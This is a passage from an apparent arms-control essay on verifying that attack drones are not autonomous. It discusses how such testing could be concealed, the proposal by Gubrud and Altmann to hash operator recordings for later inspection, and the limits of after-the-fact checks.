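How hard such work is to hide now depends on the weapon. Hundreds of drones practising attacks as a swarm would be hard to conceal from satellites and observers, but testing a cheap drone that picks one truck from a road is much easier to hide. Engineers can do a lot of the testing indoors on recorded video, and the flights would look just like tests of terminal guidance, because an observer can't see whether a person or a program chose the truck.

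Searching the software wouldn't settle the matter either. Gubrud and Altmann considered it virtually impossible to prove that a program contains no autonomous option, so they proposed checking each attack afterwards. The control station would record what the operator saw and did, then compute a short code, called a hash, from the recording. Changing even one bit of the recording would produce a different hash. The army would keep the recording secret but let inspectors collect the hash, so that it couldn't later substitute a forged recording undetected.

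For drones that destroy themselves in the attack, Altmann suggests sending the drone's data to the control station just before impact. This would need a working link when jamming is often worst, so even an honest army could lose the evidence that a person had chosen the target. The drone would also need a transmitter, which the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia didn't have.

Altmann expects inspectors to wait months after an attack, though probably not much more than a year, before asking for the recordings, so that the recordings no longer reveal anything useful to the enemy. Some signs of cheating might appear sooner, such as reactions too fast for a person or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control. An army that had prepared could convert 50,000 drones in five days and fight for months before anyone checked a recording. The risk of being caught later might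 still deter it, but inspectors couldn't stop the conversion as it happened.
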